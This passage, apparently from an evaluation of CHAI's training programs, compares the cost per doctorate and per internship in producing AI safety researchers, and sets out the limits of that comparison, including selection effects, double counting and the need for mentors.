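The cost of an internship is an estimate based on Open Philanthropy's later grant for CHAI's interns, originally $500,000 over two years, and assumes seven interns a year. It includes software and computing, which the cost of the doctorate doesn't. If the grant paid for more than seven interns a year, each one cost less.

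At these prices, one doctorate costs as much as 11 or 12 internships. If a doctorate raises a student's chance of working on safety by 45 percentage points, an internship needs to raise it by about four points to do as well for the money. That seems achievable, since a few months is long enough for interns to find out whether they like the work and to get a reference from someone in the field.

But this count gives equal weight to a new research assistant and the future head of a laboratory. It also leaves out the research they did at CHAI. An intern may produce a workshop paper in three months, while a doctoral student can spend years on a problem that can't be split into summer projects.

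Comparing CHAI with short programs by the share of participants who go on to safety jobs would also be misleading. People usually apply to a short program because they are already trying to enter the field, so a high share may mainly reflect good selection. Some of CHAI's doctoral students had other plans when they arrived at Berkeley. A short program can also count its participants' jobs within months, while some of CHAI's graduates have had years to change jobs.

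The same person can also appear in both groups. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein were CHAI interns before they began doctorates there, so a successful career for either could count as a success for both the internship and the doctorate. An internship that leads to a doctorate also doesn't remove the cost of the doctorate.

Short programs also need mentors, and most of CHAI's interns worked with doctoral students. If CHAI had funded internships instead of doctorates, it would have had to find most of those mentors elsewhere, at a time when few people had enough experience in AI safety to supervise interns.
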